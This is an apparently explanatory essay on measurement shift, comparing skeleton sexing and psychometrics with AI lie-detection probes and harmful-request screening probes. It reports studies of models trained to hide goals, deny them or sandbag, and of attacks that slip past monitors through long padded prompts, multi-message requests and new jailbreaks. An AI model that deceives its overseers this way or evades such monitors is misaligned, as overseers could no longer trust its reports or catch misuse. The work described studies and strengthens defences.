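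| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes separated trained lies from honest answers equally well, but the 2025 probe classified them little better than chance. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, the best possible cut-off for an AUROC of 0.75 gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.68, so the follow-up probe's 0.65 was near the limit. By the same estimate, about half of the 2025 probe's drop from 0.85 to 0.52 comes from weaker separation and half from a badly placed cut-off. As with the Old Kingdom skulls, a better cut-off might recover some accuracy, but finding it would require labelled lies from the new setting.

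### Running the hidden behaviour by prompt

The trained models' lies differed from those in the trivia test in both subject and origin, and either difference could have caused the drop. To separate the two, Cooney and colleagues used a system prompt to give an ordinary Qwen model the gender behaviour. This model told the same lie as the trained models, but because of its prompt rather than its training.

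The 2025 probe failed here too, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68. Training the models therefore can't be the main reason it failed, and the probe seems to transfer poorly to this kind of lie however the lie arises. The follow-up probe scored 0.85, so it can evidently detect this kind of denial, and its lower score on the trained models probably comes from their training.

This comparison covers one family of hidden behaviours and one base model, and it doesn't establish what the training changed. Training may have changed how a lie appears in the activations, which would be a measurement shift. Or it may have made the denial a habit that no longer contradicts anything the model represents as true, in which case the error would be in the label rather than the probe.

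A fourth detector did far better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies. It uses another language model as a judge, which reads the answer together with the reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. But the labelling method favours this judge. To be confident that a model held its hidden belief, Cooney and colleagues kept only responses whose reasoning clearly showed it, so the judge was tested only on lies that a reader could identify from the reasoning. On prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, which does not produce such reasoning, the judge scored 0.53.

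### The right information and the wrong direction

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested whether lie probes, like some truth probes, fail because they use the wrong direction even though the information is present. Using Llama 3.1 8B, they trained one probe on the role-play scenarios from 2025 and applied it to three other sets from the same study. They then trained new probes on labelled cases from each of those sets.

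| Test set | AUROC of the role-play probe | AUROC of a probe trained on the test set's own cases |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, "Report" | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, "Confirm" | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The activations contained information that separated the two categories, but the role-play probe missed much of it. The new probes used only the 100 directions in which the role-play activations varied most (their top principal components), so the information was in directions that also vary during role-play.

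Yoo and Skapars also selected components one at a time, adding whichever most improved the role-play probe on the new data. A probe that still learned its weights only from role-play reached 0.929 on the "Report" set with about 15 components and 0.832 on sandbagging with about 14. The role-play data could therefore have produced a good probe if someone had known which components to ignore, but Yoo and Skapars needed labels from the new data to identify them.

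They also tried choosing components without such labels. A language model described the contrast between the texts that scored highest and lowest on each component, then rated how likely that contrast was to hold elsewhere. Using the 19 highest-rated components raised the AUROC on the "Report" set from 0.706 to 0.881, but on sandbagging only from 0.606 to 0.662. The method is promising for someone without labels, although it doesn't predict how large the gain will be.

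These results come from one small model and one source of training data. A probe trained on cases from the test set can also exploit a confound in that set, so it may achieve a high AUROC without detecting lies.

### One probe or several

Natarajan and colleagues found the same gap across ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B. Probes trained on a dataset's own cases had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. With the 2025 instructions, the AUROC ranged from 0.984 to 0.374, which is worse than guessing. In one scenario from the worst dataset, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and a customer asks whether the company knew of software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The probe flagged the truthful answer. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe gives high scores to honest answers when the assigned role calls for a lie.

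They trained 2,000 probes to find out which choices affected performance. The pair of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation and the choice of facts for 2.5%. They then wrote new pairs, many aimed at one type of deception, such as bluffing, evasion or concealment. The best single probe raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721, and choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

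The last figure is too optimistic, because the team chose each probe by its performance on the test data. So they also generated artificial datasets for 16 types of deception and applied the matching probe to each. The matching probe beat the original in 12 of them. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should decide which deception they fear and build a probe for it. That is reasonable advice for a company worried about one known problem, but it helps less against a model that deceives in a way nobody foresaw, because choosing the probe would then require labels.

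### What else the probes detect

More varied training data can remove some confounds. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on honest and deceptive instructions in four Gemma 3 models. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on familiar data. Kumar then told the models to answer in styles such as a pirate's, a poet's or a robot's. In the largest model, the average AUROC over eight styles fell to 0.485, about the same as guessing. After Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the AUROC averaged 0.983 on the other four.

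Most of that recovery came from Kumar's switch to a different layer for the second experiment. At that layer, a probe trained without any added styles already averaged 0.921 on the same four. Adding the styles raised the average to 0.98, which is still a useful improvement and suggests that some of the fragility comes from narrow training data and can be repaired.

In 29% to 41% of Kumar's "deceptive" cases, the model gave the correct answer despite being instructed to lie. Probes trained on the original data separated these cases from honest answers as well as they separated actual lies from honest answers. The probes therefore seem to detect that the model is working under a deceptive instruction. This might be useful for catching an intention to deceive, but it does not show whether a given answer is a lie.

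von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such confounds directly. They built tests in which truth goes against a feature that usually accompanies it. One test asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then compares the answers "(13)" and "[11]". The true answer disobeys the instruction about brackets, and the false one follows it. In a second test, earlier examples make the false answer the more probable one. A third gives the model a character who privately holds a false belief. All eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new linear probe, whose training data included true answers that broke instructions, passed them all.

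Asking the model a follow-up question doesn't reliably remove confounds. In tests reported in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), researchers asked whether the last response was truthful and inserted "Yes" as the model's reply before applying a probe. For Llama models, this improved the probe a great deal on one dataset, slightly on another and not at all on a third. For Qwen models, it made the probe somewhat worse.

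Probes may also fail because many training texts, including the facts in the 2025 pairs, were not written by the model being probed. Researchers call such text off-policy. A probe trained on it might learn how a model processes someone else's falsehoods, which could differ from how it produces its own. In *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, Kirch and colleagues tested probes for eight kinds of behaviour. When the subject matter changed between training and testing, the AUROC fell most for deception. It is therefore especially important that a lie detector's training data resemble the text it will be used on, whether or not the model wrote the training data.

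### Whether the labelled lies are lies

All these comparisons assume the labels are correct. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers do not yet have the labels they need. Chughtai had worked on the 2025 probe. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief in someone to achieve something, and describes several ways behaviour can look strategically deceptive when it isn't.

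A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may only be responding to the name, without modelling what those users will believe. Similarly, a dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may only have learned that whining gets it into the garden, with no idea of what its owner will believe.

The model may instead be playing a role. One common test casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its reply like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and voice. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to write prompts like those in this test, it often said an AI safety researcher. An actor who speaks a false line isn't trying to deceive the audience, so a detector that doesn't flag a false statement made in a role may be working properly.

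A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop this identity. If Gemini then believes it is Qwen, its claim to be Qwen is false but honest. In the other role-plays, a Gemini model almost always returned to its real identity when they told it to stop pretending, so two similar-looking prompts can need different labels.

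Smith and colleagues also examine ways around the problem. Researchers could try to detect any statement the model believes is false, whether or not it intends to deceive. Such statements are easier to produce and include every outright lie, but labelling them still requires knowing what the model believes. Researchers could also label lies using reasoning traces, which can show an intention to deceive quite clearly in current models. But they then couldn't tell whether a detector picks up lies in general or only those where the model's reasoning reveals that intention.

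Training a chosen belief into a model seems to offer more control, but it also directly shapes what the model does. Researchers have found that implanted beliefs don't always take hold, especially if they are implausible. Researchers can also study agents at work, whose actions can contradict their words. This behaviour is richer evidence, but it usually has more possible explanations. Smith and colleagues don't rule out that probes trained on simple lies happen to generalise to strategic ones, but they point out that nobody could confirm this without some trustworthy examples of strategic deception.

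Von Klinski and colleagues settle the question of role-play by definition. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the same model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even when the model is playing a flat-earther. This definition gives clear labels and suits anyone who wants to protect users from false information. But it would also count the secret agent's story as a lie, so a probe's success on these labels is weak evidence that it can detect strategic deception.

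### The circle in verifying beliefs

Cooney and colleagues describe a circularity in any test of a lie-detecting probe. To show that a statement is a lie, researchers must show that the model believes the opposite, which is itself a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that some method has already detected. This is a version of the extrapolator's circle, with the added problem that the test leaves out the lies that are hardest to detect.

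Researchers usually establish what the model believes in one setting and assume that it still believes this in another. Liars' Bench, a large collection of honest and deceptive answers that Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, often does this. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) notes that in three of the benchmark's settings, the label depends on how the model answered separate, neutral prompts. A probe can't find such a label in the words of the transcript, which removes one shortcut. But the label is wrong if the pressure in the second setting changed the model's belief.

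Errors in the answer key add to the problem. One part of Liars' Bench asks multiple-choice questions on dangerous topics. If the model answers correctly under neutral prompts but wrongly when the user mentions a harmful purpose, the wrong answer counts as a lie. Cooney and colleagues had another language model check the answer key for the Llama 3.3 70B examples. It disagreed with the key in 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the supposedly honest cases. The checking model makes mistakes too, but with this many disputed answers, a perfect lie detector could score poorly.

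The same team reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to hide. Many of these models derive from Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable answers about itself even without such training. It falsely confessed by answering yes to 4 of 22 questions, including one about whether it had a hidden objective.

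Cooney and colleagues also tested how their own models behaved outside the training data. They wrote tasks, such as translations, in which the user's gender mattered but nobody asked about it. The older version of Qwen acted on the gender it had been trained on in 60% of cases, and the newer version did so in 78%. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions. This is better evidence of a belief than a denial alone, because a reflex would be unlikely to extend to unfamiliar tasks, but it can't show that the belief was active during each denial.

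### A larger reference set

The best case for lie probes comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). Its training data uses falsehoods that contradict something in the transcript itself. For example, a model gives a wrong answer and then replies "Yes" when someone asks whether it answered accurately. The labels depend only on the transcript, not on what a model believes, so the same data can be used for many models. The team assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half honest and half deceptive.

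Their most powerful probe is a small neural network that combines activations from six layers and many tokens. To score a case, they ask the model a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", insert "Yes" and then "No" as its reply, and take the difference between the probe's two scores, so anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally cancels out. This protects against one kind of measurement shift without any labels from the target data.

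The hardest test used two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, though only one was trained to pursue it. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts look alike, so no reader could tell which denials were lies. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a cut-off set on familiar data, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues also report success in the setting where Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective.

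This is strong evidence that the earlier failures weren't inevitable. It also suggests that probes can work even when trained on off-policy text, because each probed model had written at most 3% of the collection. More varied instructions alone had not been enough. When Cooney and colleagues retrained the 2025 probe on the more varied data from Natarajan's team, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. The new work changed the amount of data, the kind of probe and the scoring all at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

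The labels in the hidden-goal test still rest on the assumption that training instilled the goal as a belief, which Smith and colleagues warn against taking for granted. The two models might also differ in some other way, such as how familiar the goal is to them. But the probe was trained on contradictions within transcripts, without labels that would teach it to recognise a trained goal. It is therefore more likely to have succeeded by detecting lying than by detecting some other difference, at least for goals that researchers deliberately trained into a model.

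### How much a detector has to prove

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one, which is that a detector could support a claim such as "this model does not have that goal, with at least 95% probability". Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a hidden goal, and a detector correctly classifies 65% of lying models and 65% of honest ones. If it classifies the model's denial as honest, the probability of a hidden goal falls only to 35%. The best balanced accuracy that Cooney and colleagues obtained from a single-layer detector on one of the most capable models they tested was 91%. If the detector were that accurate on both lying and honest models, the probability would fall to 9%. With the error rates from Hollinsworth and colleagues' hidden-goal test, it would fall to about 6%.

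That is close to the 5% target, but only if those rates hold for a goal that nobody deliberately trained into the model. The rates might also change if a model had learned to evade the detector, which Cooney and colleagues did not test. Asking the same model many questions would help less than it seems to, because a probe that misses one denial may miss the others for the same reason.

The weak hope is that a detector can contribute to an investigation alongside other evidence, even if it sometimes responds to misbehaviour in general. The corrected 2025 probe could already be useful for this purpose. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are lies, and the probe detects 73% of lies and flags 1% of honest responses. It would flag about 1,070 responses, of which 73 would be lies. Only about 7% of flags would be correct, so a single flag would not be enough to accuse a model of lying. But investigators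 could find most of the lies by reading only the flagged responses, about 1% of the total, and checking them against the model's reasoning and actions. *AgentDecept* likewise treats probes as a complement to audits of behaviour. Smith and colleagues have doubts about the labels, but they think the difficulties can be overcome and are optimistic about studying agents in complex tasks.

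## Probes that screen requests in deployed systems

Companies that run chatbots use probes to detect harmful requests, such as requests for help breaking into a computer network. These probes are easier to test than lie detectors, because an expert can usually label a request by reading it, without knowing what the model believes. Developers can also predict many of the ways real requests will differ from their reference set. Users will paste in long documents, spread a request over several messages and ask innocent questions about dangerous subjects. Developers can collect and label examples of each before deploying the probe.

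Probes also add little to the cost of running a service, because they reuse activations that the language model has already computed. Having a second language model read every request could double that cost. But harmful requests are rare, so most of a probe's flags would be false alarms, as with the lie detectors. Suppose 100 of a million requests are attacks. A probe that detects 91 of them and flags 0.7% of the harmless requests would raise about 7,000 false alarms, so just over 1% of its flags would be correct. Developers therefore often build a cascade, in which the probe passes only suspicious or doubtful requests to a larger model for a second judgement.

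### Listing the shifts in advance

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models. The team trained them on 3,175 examples, all but 41 of them short, and used a second dataset to set the cut-offs. It then tested the probes on nine more datasets, each differing from the earlier data in a known way. For instance, the ordinary requests used to set the cut-offs were unrelated to programming, while those in the test were all about it.

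The greatest difference was in length. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code, and the long attacks contained a short harmful request among similar material. Training one probe on long prompts worked well but cost 22 times as much, so the team looked for designs that learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

### How a long text dilutes a short signal

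The simplest probe, like the lie probe from 2025, averages its scores over all the tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score 3 each, every token of ordinary code scores −1, and the cut-off is 0. On its own, the request scores 3. Among 900,000 tokens of code, the average is (50 × 3 − 900,000) / 900,050, or −0.9998, almost the same as the code alone. The 50 tokens still score 3 each, so length alone causes this measurement shift.

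An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but harmful tokens can still have little effect on the score of a long prompt. Even if each harmful token counts 1,000 times as much as a token of code, the 50 harmful tokens carry only 5% of the total weight in the long prompt, and the score is −0.8.

Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax design replaces the average with a maximum. It scores every token in several ways, takes the highest score from each, and adds these up. With only one way of scoring, the example would score 3 no matter how much code surrounded the request.

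But using the highest token score can cause false alarms in long texts. If one code token in a million scores above the cut-off, a harmless prompt of 200 tokens has a 0.02% chance of a false alarm, while one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. The probe that the team selected for further work is a compromise that takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. With equal weights, a stray code token that scores 3 among nine that score −1 gives an average of only −0.6, while a run of ten harmful tokens that each score 3 still gives an average of 3.

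### Error rates for each shift

The last column below shows how well Gemini 2.5 Flash did when the team asked it to classify the prompts itself. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

| | Averaging probe | Attention probe | MultiMax | Ten-token windows | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | | |
| Ordinary, short | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
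| Ordinary, long | 0.5% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 4.7% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | | |
| Short | 13.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long | 99.1% | 87.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Over several messages | 63.3% | 35.9% | 30.5% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 5.2% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
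| Newly generated jailbreaks | 47.6% | 43.4% | 44.8% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

MultiMax missed almost no long attacks, but it flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts, and a version with 20 ways of scoring flagged 82%. The probe with ten-token windows kept both errors low on long prompts, but it missed about a quarter of the attacks spread over several messages and 42% of the newly generated jailbreaks.

The team also combined the nine rates into one weighted error, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count most. The averaging probe scored 6.2% on this measure, which sounds respectable for a probe that missed nearly every long attack. (The article says that missed attacks have a weight of 5, but its printed totals fit a weight of 2. With a weight of 5, the figure would be about 12%.)

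In Kramár and colleagues' table, one variant of their probe has a combined error of 2.5%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though they write that this variant outperformed every language model they tried. But the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. A cascade that sent 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error are wide.

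### Harmful meaning or familiar wording

The probes in *False Sense of Security* did badly on new datasets, and the paper argues that they had learned to detect wording instead of harm. To test this, the researchers had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o make harmful requests harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged most of these rewrites as malicious, classifying only 8% to 37% correctly. When GPT-4o rephrased the rewrites to remove the familiar sentence patterns, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Single words also misled the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

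The recovery after rephrasing doesn't show that the probes could recognise harmless meaning, because a probe that treated all unfamiliar wording as harmless would also do well on harmless sentences. Such a probe would miss harmful requests from new datasets, and the probes tested detected only between 0% and 43% of those.

The paper also reports that a simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate on familiar data. This shows only that wording was enough to pass the original test, and the rewrites are better evidence that the probes relied on wording. When the researchers asked the language models directly, the models classified at least 96% of the original requests correctly, so they had information about harm that the probes failed to use.

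These results are compatible with the Gemini study because the two teams trained their probes very differently. *False Sense of Security* trained each probe on one malicious dataset and one harmless dataset, so the probe could separate them by any difference in style instead of by harm. Kramár and colleagues included harmless security questions in training, which made security vocabulary less useful for identifying attacks. Their selected probe flagged 6.7% of such questions in the test. But those questions didn't match the attacks word for word, so the probe may still rely partly on wording.

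Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, used 450 closer pairs, each with a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic. Probes trained on broad data had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on similar data, but only 0.70 to 0.86 on the main set of 70 pairs. At their original cut-offs, they detected at least 94% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. With new cut-offs, their balanced error was still 23% to 33%. Probes trained on matched pairs did separate harmful from legitimate requests in all three models tested. The activations therefore contained the necessary information, but the probes had not learned to use it from the broad data.

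Larger reference sets of this kind now exist. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that the words alone reveal the label in many public safety datasets. They built six new datasets from pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label, with up to a million examples each. On all six, probes made fewer errors in larger models and with more labeled examples. But the tests used the same six datasets, so they don't show how well the probes would work on other kinds of requests.

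Changing the prompt can also help a probe work on new data. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, followed each request with a short instruction to classify it and read the model's activations at that instruction. This raised the average AUROC by up to about 0.04 on datasets left out of training. The instruction worked about as well when it called the two categories just "A" and "B".

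### A probe on live traffic

Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses a probe as the first stage of a system that screens for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe reads the request together with the model's reply while the model is still writing it (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). It averages scores over neighbouring tokens, so a single odd token is unlikely to trigger it.

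In December 2025 the team ran the system in shadow mode, recording what it would do on live traffic without letting it act. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. The system would therefore have wrongly refused at most 0.05% of exchanges. The test couldn't measure how many harmful exchanges the system missed, because nobody knew how many the traffic contained.

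The team compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which came from a random sample of 5,000 conversations and so represents about 19 extra refusals. This comparison probably overstates the improvement. In the newer paper's own comparison, the previous generation of the system refused 0.073%.

### What these tests permit

Tests like these justify only a limited claim. Google could say that one probe, on one model and at one cut-off, misses about 3% of attacks in long prompts full of code and flags about 1% of similar harmless prompts. The claim doesn't extend to languages or subjects that nobody tested. Anthropic stated such limits for the cybersecurity classifiers of Claude Fable 5, a model it released in 2026, by listing the harms it did and did not design them to prevent.

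The rates also have margins of error. Kramár and colleagues give two conflicting counts of their long attack prompts, 1,718 and 436, but nearly all the reported miss rates are consistent with a test of 231 prompts. If that number is right, the selected probe missed seven, and its true miss rate on such prompts could be from about 1.5% to 6%.

A low average error rate can hide mistakes on simple requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that in June 2026, Fable 5's filters switched the user to a less capable model for asking "What is protein?" The model soon answered the question normally. A developer can find such errors by regularly reading a sample of the flagged requests.

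Missed attacks are much harder to find. In the earlier example, the probe missed nine attacks among about 993,000 unflagged requests, so reviewers choosing at random would read about 110,000 requests for each missed attack they found. Sampling more heavily just below the cut-off makes this easier if the missed attacks score close to it. Developers also need to keep testing the probe on labelled attacks.

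Developers need to retest a probe whenever the model changes, because the probe's input is that model's activations. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set cut-offs to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced each model with an updated version and gave it the same prompts. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest increase was from 1.0% to 15.1%. AUROC, which measures how well a probe separates harmful from harmless prompts across all cut-offs, never changed by more than 0.006, so checking it alone would have missed the problem.

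This is the same failure as in the cemetery with smaller thigh bones, but the developer has a remedy that the archaeologist lacked. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and moved the cut-off, which brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of their first round. Testing whether the probe still detects attacks requires labelled harmful prompts.

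### People who adapt to the classifier

When a probe blocks a harmful request, the person who sent it can try something else. People keep the requests that work and drop the ones that don't, so the probe increasingly receives harmful requests that it fails to flag. A test set collected before the probe was deployed can't represent these requests. If the developer corrects the probe's mistakes and collects a new test set, people will change their requests again.

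Even a low miss rate gives limited protection against a persistent attacker. If a probe missed 3% of attacks and attempts were independent, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed 78% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a person who finds a gap can use it repeatedly or tell others about it. But repeated attempts also produce repeated flags, which can help the developer find the account responsible. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not greatly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and present the methods as a supplement to measures aimed at users.

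Developers can add new cases to the list of shifts by monitoring their systems after release. A threat report from Anthropic (2026) describes misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. But a developer can learn from such misuse only after someone has attempted it.

Developers also pay people to attack a system before others do, and report how much effort it takes to break. Anthropic's testers spent about 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts on the system with the probe. They found one serious weakness, after 30 hours, but did not find a single method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. Such results depend on who does the testing. Testers in the same paid programme had also found no such method against an earlier cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose that experts outside the programme did.

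## Checks that separate a real difference from a measurement shift

The seven cases differ in whether anyone could find out the true categories of the target data, and in what researchers did when nobody could.

| Case | What changed | Labels for the target data? | Most informative check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexing skeletons | Build, preservation | Often, from DNA or proteins | Second instrument | Pelvis mostly reliable, skull much less so |
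| Assigning skulls to populations | True population missing from the list | Only for skulls of known origin | Removing the right group from the list | Many wrong assignments look typical |
| Marks on fossil bone | Age, wear, animals, photography | No | Two photographs of one mark | Unresolved |
| Height scores | Ancestry and environment together | Not for genetic height | Comparing siblings | Most evidence of selection disappeared |
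| Truth probes | Negation, wording, difficulty | Yes, for known facts | Reversing a confound | Narrowly trained probes often fail |
| Lie probes | Origin and type of lie | Disputed | Producing the same lie by prompt | Older probes failed, a newer one did well |
| Screening requests | Length, conversations, jailbreaks, model updates | Yes, by reading them | Labelled tests of each shift | Low error rates on some shifts, high on others |

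Labels explain much but not all of this pattern. The height dispute has a fairly clear answer even though nobody can look up a dead person's genetic height. Six checks can help separate a real difference from a measurement shift. Labelling some of the target data usually gives the strongest evidence, and finding that a case looks typical gives the weakest.

### Labelling a random sample

The most direct check is to pick target cases at random, find out their true categories and count the classifier's errors. It needs no assumption about how closely the target data resemble the reference set.

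Even a perfect result leaves room for some errors. If a classifier gets a share p of the target cases wrong, the chance that it makes no errors in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest error rate that would still give a perfect result 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a classifier makes no errors on n random cases, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. If a classifier correctly sexes 60 random skeletons out of 60, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is at most about 5%. With 300 out of 300, the limit falls to about 1%. With one error in 60, the limit is about 8%.

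*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this rule of three to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that a technique is safe because a series of operations had no complications. It credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?"

The limit applies to all the cases together and can be much weaker for a rare category. If only six of the 60 skeletons were men, the error rate for men could still be almost 40%. The problem is worse for rare attacks on a chatbot. Reviewers who read 300 random unflagged requests and find no attacks can conclude that at most 1% of unflagged requests are attacks, which could still mean 10,000 missed attacks in a million unflagged requests.

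A cautious limit can also mislead when someone uses it as an estimate in a later calculation, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. Suppose 10% of the skeletons in a soldiers' cemetery appear to be female. An archaeologist who has found no errors among 60 known men might cautiously assume that the method misclassifies 5% of men, and so reduce the estimated share of women to about 5%. If the method makes almost no errors, this correction wrongly removes about half of the women from the estimate. Winkler and colleagues recommend combining the sample with whatever else is known about the error rate.

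The sample must also be random, but researchers can often label only the easier cases, and a perfect score on those is weak evidence of how well the classifier does on the others. For example, DNA survives best in well-preserved skeletons, which are also the easiest to sex from the bones. Similarly, Cooney and colleagues could confirm trained lies only where the model's reasoning revealed them.

### A second instrument

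Researchers usually get labels from another method, which also makes errors. Agreement between two methods is most informative when their errors have different causes. Suppose two ways of sexing skeletons are each wrong 5% of the time, for unrelated reasons. When they agree, both are wrong about 0.3% of the time. If half of each method's errors come from a shared cause, this rises to 2.7%.

Buonasera and colleagues compared three methods of estimating sex on their 55 Californian skeletons. They got a result from proteins for all 55, from DNA for 50 and from bones for 28. The protein and bone results matched in 27 of those 28 cases. The older burials had about a tenth as much DNA, but their protein signal was no weaker, so age affected the DNA method much more than the protein method.

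When two methods disagree, the newer one may be wrong, as DNA results often were for samples that contained little DNA. A third method can help settle the disagreement, as proteins did for those samples. In Porto, the same wet, acidic soil damaged both the bones and the DNA, so a disagreement between their results is harder to interpret.

Several models trained on the same data, such as the networks that identified leopard bites on *Homo habilis*, don't count as independent instruments.

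### The same items under both conditions

If researchers measure the same thing under the old and new conditions, any change in the result must come from the measurement. Shire and Kim used the same prompts before and after model updates, so the extra false alarms they found after the updates were a measurement shift.

An archaeologist can't measure an ancient man as he would have been in a modern population. Psychologists have a similar problem when they compare the test scores of different groups, and they have developed a partial substitute. They want a test to have measurement invariance, which means that

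P(score given ability and group) = P(score given ability)

A measurement shift occurs when people with equal ability have different chances of getting a given score depending on their group. To look for one, psychologists use anchor items, which are questions they believe work equally well in both groups. They match people from the two groups on their anchor scores, then compare how the matched people answer another question.

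In this invented example, English speakers answer a question correctly 82% of the time and Spanish speakers 70% of the time. The last two columns give two possible explanations.

| | English speakers | Spanish speakers, real difference | Spanish speakers, measurement shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who score high on the anchors | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| High scorers who answer correctly | 90% | 90% | 78% |
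| Low scorers who answer correctly | 50% | 50% | 38% |
| Everyone who answers correctly | 82% | 70% | 70% |

If the difference is real, Spanish and English speakers with the same anchor scores do equally well on the question, and fewer Spanish speakers score high on the anchors. If translation made the question harder, Spanish speakers do worse on it than English speakers with the same anchor scores.

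This method fails if the anchors have shifted too. If the translation made every anchor harder, Spanish speakers would score lower on all of them and the shift would look like a real difference. Choosing good anchors therefore requires some of the knowledge the check is supposed to provide.

Borsboom (2006), in *When Does Measurement Invariance Matter?*, describes how hard this choice can be. Five analyses checked the same 21-question test of mental functioning for bias between English and Spanish speakers. Their results matched on only nine questions, five of them fair and four biased. One analysis found bias in a question that another had used as an anchor.

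Different questions in that test favoured different groups, so the biases almost cancelled out in the total score. Removing only the four questions that everyone considered biased could therefore have made the total less fair. The errors in the height scores tended to favour the same region, so they added up instead.

### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers who can create their own cases can hold the property fixed and vary something else, which should leave the score about the same. They can also vary the property and hold everything else fixed, which should change the score. Both tests are necessary, because a classifier that gives every case the same score passes the first, and one that responds to both the property and a confound can pass the second.

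Cooney and colleagues used the first kind of test when they produced the same lie by prompting instead of training. Other researchers used the second kind when they rewrote a request about bombs as one about bread.

The main difficulty with these checks is changing only one property of the data at a time. *Rift* (2026) reports that a lie probe trained only on English averaged an AUROC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. But the prompts for lies were longer than those for honest answers, so the probe could have been detecting length. The researchers added neutral filler to the honest prompts, which raised their average length from 42.8 to 72.9 tokens and matched that of the lie prompts. They concluded that the probe was detecting deception.

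Adding filler to only the honest prompts removes the difference in length, but a probe could then learn to detect the absence of filler. Adding varying amounts of filler to both kinds of prompt would be a better test.

Such experiments can also cover only the features that someone thinks to vary. With fossils, researchers can vary how they photograph a mark but not what made it, so the second test has to use new marks made on fresh bone.

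### Negative controls

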